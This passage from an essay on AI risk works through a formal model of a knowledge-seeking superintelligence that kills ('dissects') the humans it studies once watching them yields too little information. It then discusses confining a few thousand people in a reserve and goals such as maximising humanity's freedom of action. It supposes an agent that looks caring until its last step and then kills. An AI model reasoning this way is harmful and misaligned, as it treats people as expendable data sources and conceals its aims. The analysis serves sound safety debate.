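People can still protect themselves by having more to reveal, because killing them is irreversible. Suppose watching the village now yields $g$ bits per step, and dissecting the villagers would yield $D$ bits about their bodies that watching never reveals. Dissection would also end everything the agent could learn by watching. Waiting one more step earns the agent $g$ bits and delays the $D$ bits, which costs it $(1-\gamma)D$. If $g$ falls over time, the agent dissects the villagers once

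$$g < (1-\gamma)\,D$$

The table shows results for $D$ = 20 bits, assuming that watching yields 1 bit at first and 1 per cent less at each later step.

| Discount factor | Yield below which the agent dissects | Steps of watching first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 bits | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 bits | 161 |
| 0.999 | 0.02 bits | 390 |
| 0.9999 | 0.002 bits | 619 |

Looking ten times further ahead gains the villagers only about 230 more steps. They would be safe from an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 if watching them yielded 1 bit per step forever. But under a prior with finite entropy, the agent can expect to learn only a finite amount in total, so the information it expects to gain per step must eventually dwindle.

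Leike and Hutter define knowledge seekers that have a fixed lifespan and count all information equally up to the last step. If watching the villagers yields 1 bit per step throughout, such an agent leaves them alone until its last step, and nobody could tell it from an agent that cared about them. On the last step it dissects them, because it has no future observations to lose.

A real agent has a reason for caution that the formula leaves out. The ideal agent starts with every hypothesis in its model class, so it knows in advance every question it might want to ask. An agent with limited computing power may think of a new question after the villagers are dead, when it cannot answer that question from its recording. This supports Musk's view that a sensible investigator would keep the originals, especially when keeping them takes few resources.

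A knowledge-seeking agent would not need to preserve everyone. Musk told Patel that many copies of the same robot add little, and the same is true of people. If an agent starts with no idea how common a trait is, each person it examines teaches it less than the one before, as with flips of a coin of unknown bias. The thousandth person adds only about 0.0007 bits. The agent might learn nearly as much about human nature from a few thousand people in a reserve as from eight billion living freely, and the reserve would be easier to run as an experiment.

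### Putting people into the goal

In an interview for *Tablet* magazine in December 2026, Musk again compared people to chimpanzees, with a superintelligence watching their wars and taking notes. But he also praised an idea he had heard years earlier at an AI safety meeting in Puerto Rico, that an AI should maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. Under that goal, people would still matter after the AI had finished studying them. However, the goal is different from curiosity, and somebody would have to define freedom of action precisely enough for an AI to pursue it.

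SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, and SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a prospectus for its share offering, calls Grok part of a mission to advance "humanity's understanding of the universe". As Mowshowitz points out, a goal that humans should understand the universe requires humans, unlike a goal that some mind should understand it. An agent with the first goal would need living people to teach, but the goal would leave open how many people it kept and whether they had any say in what they learned.
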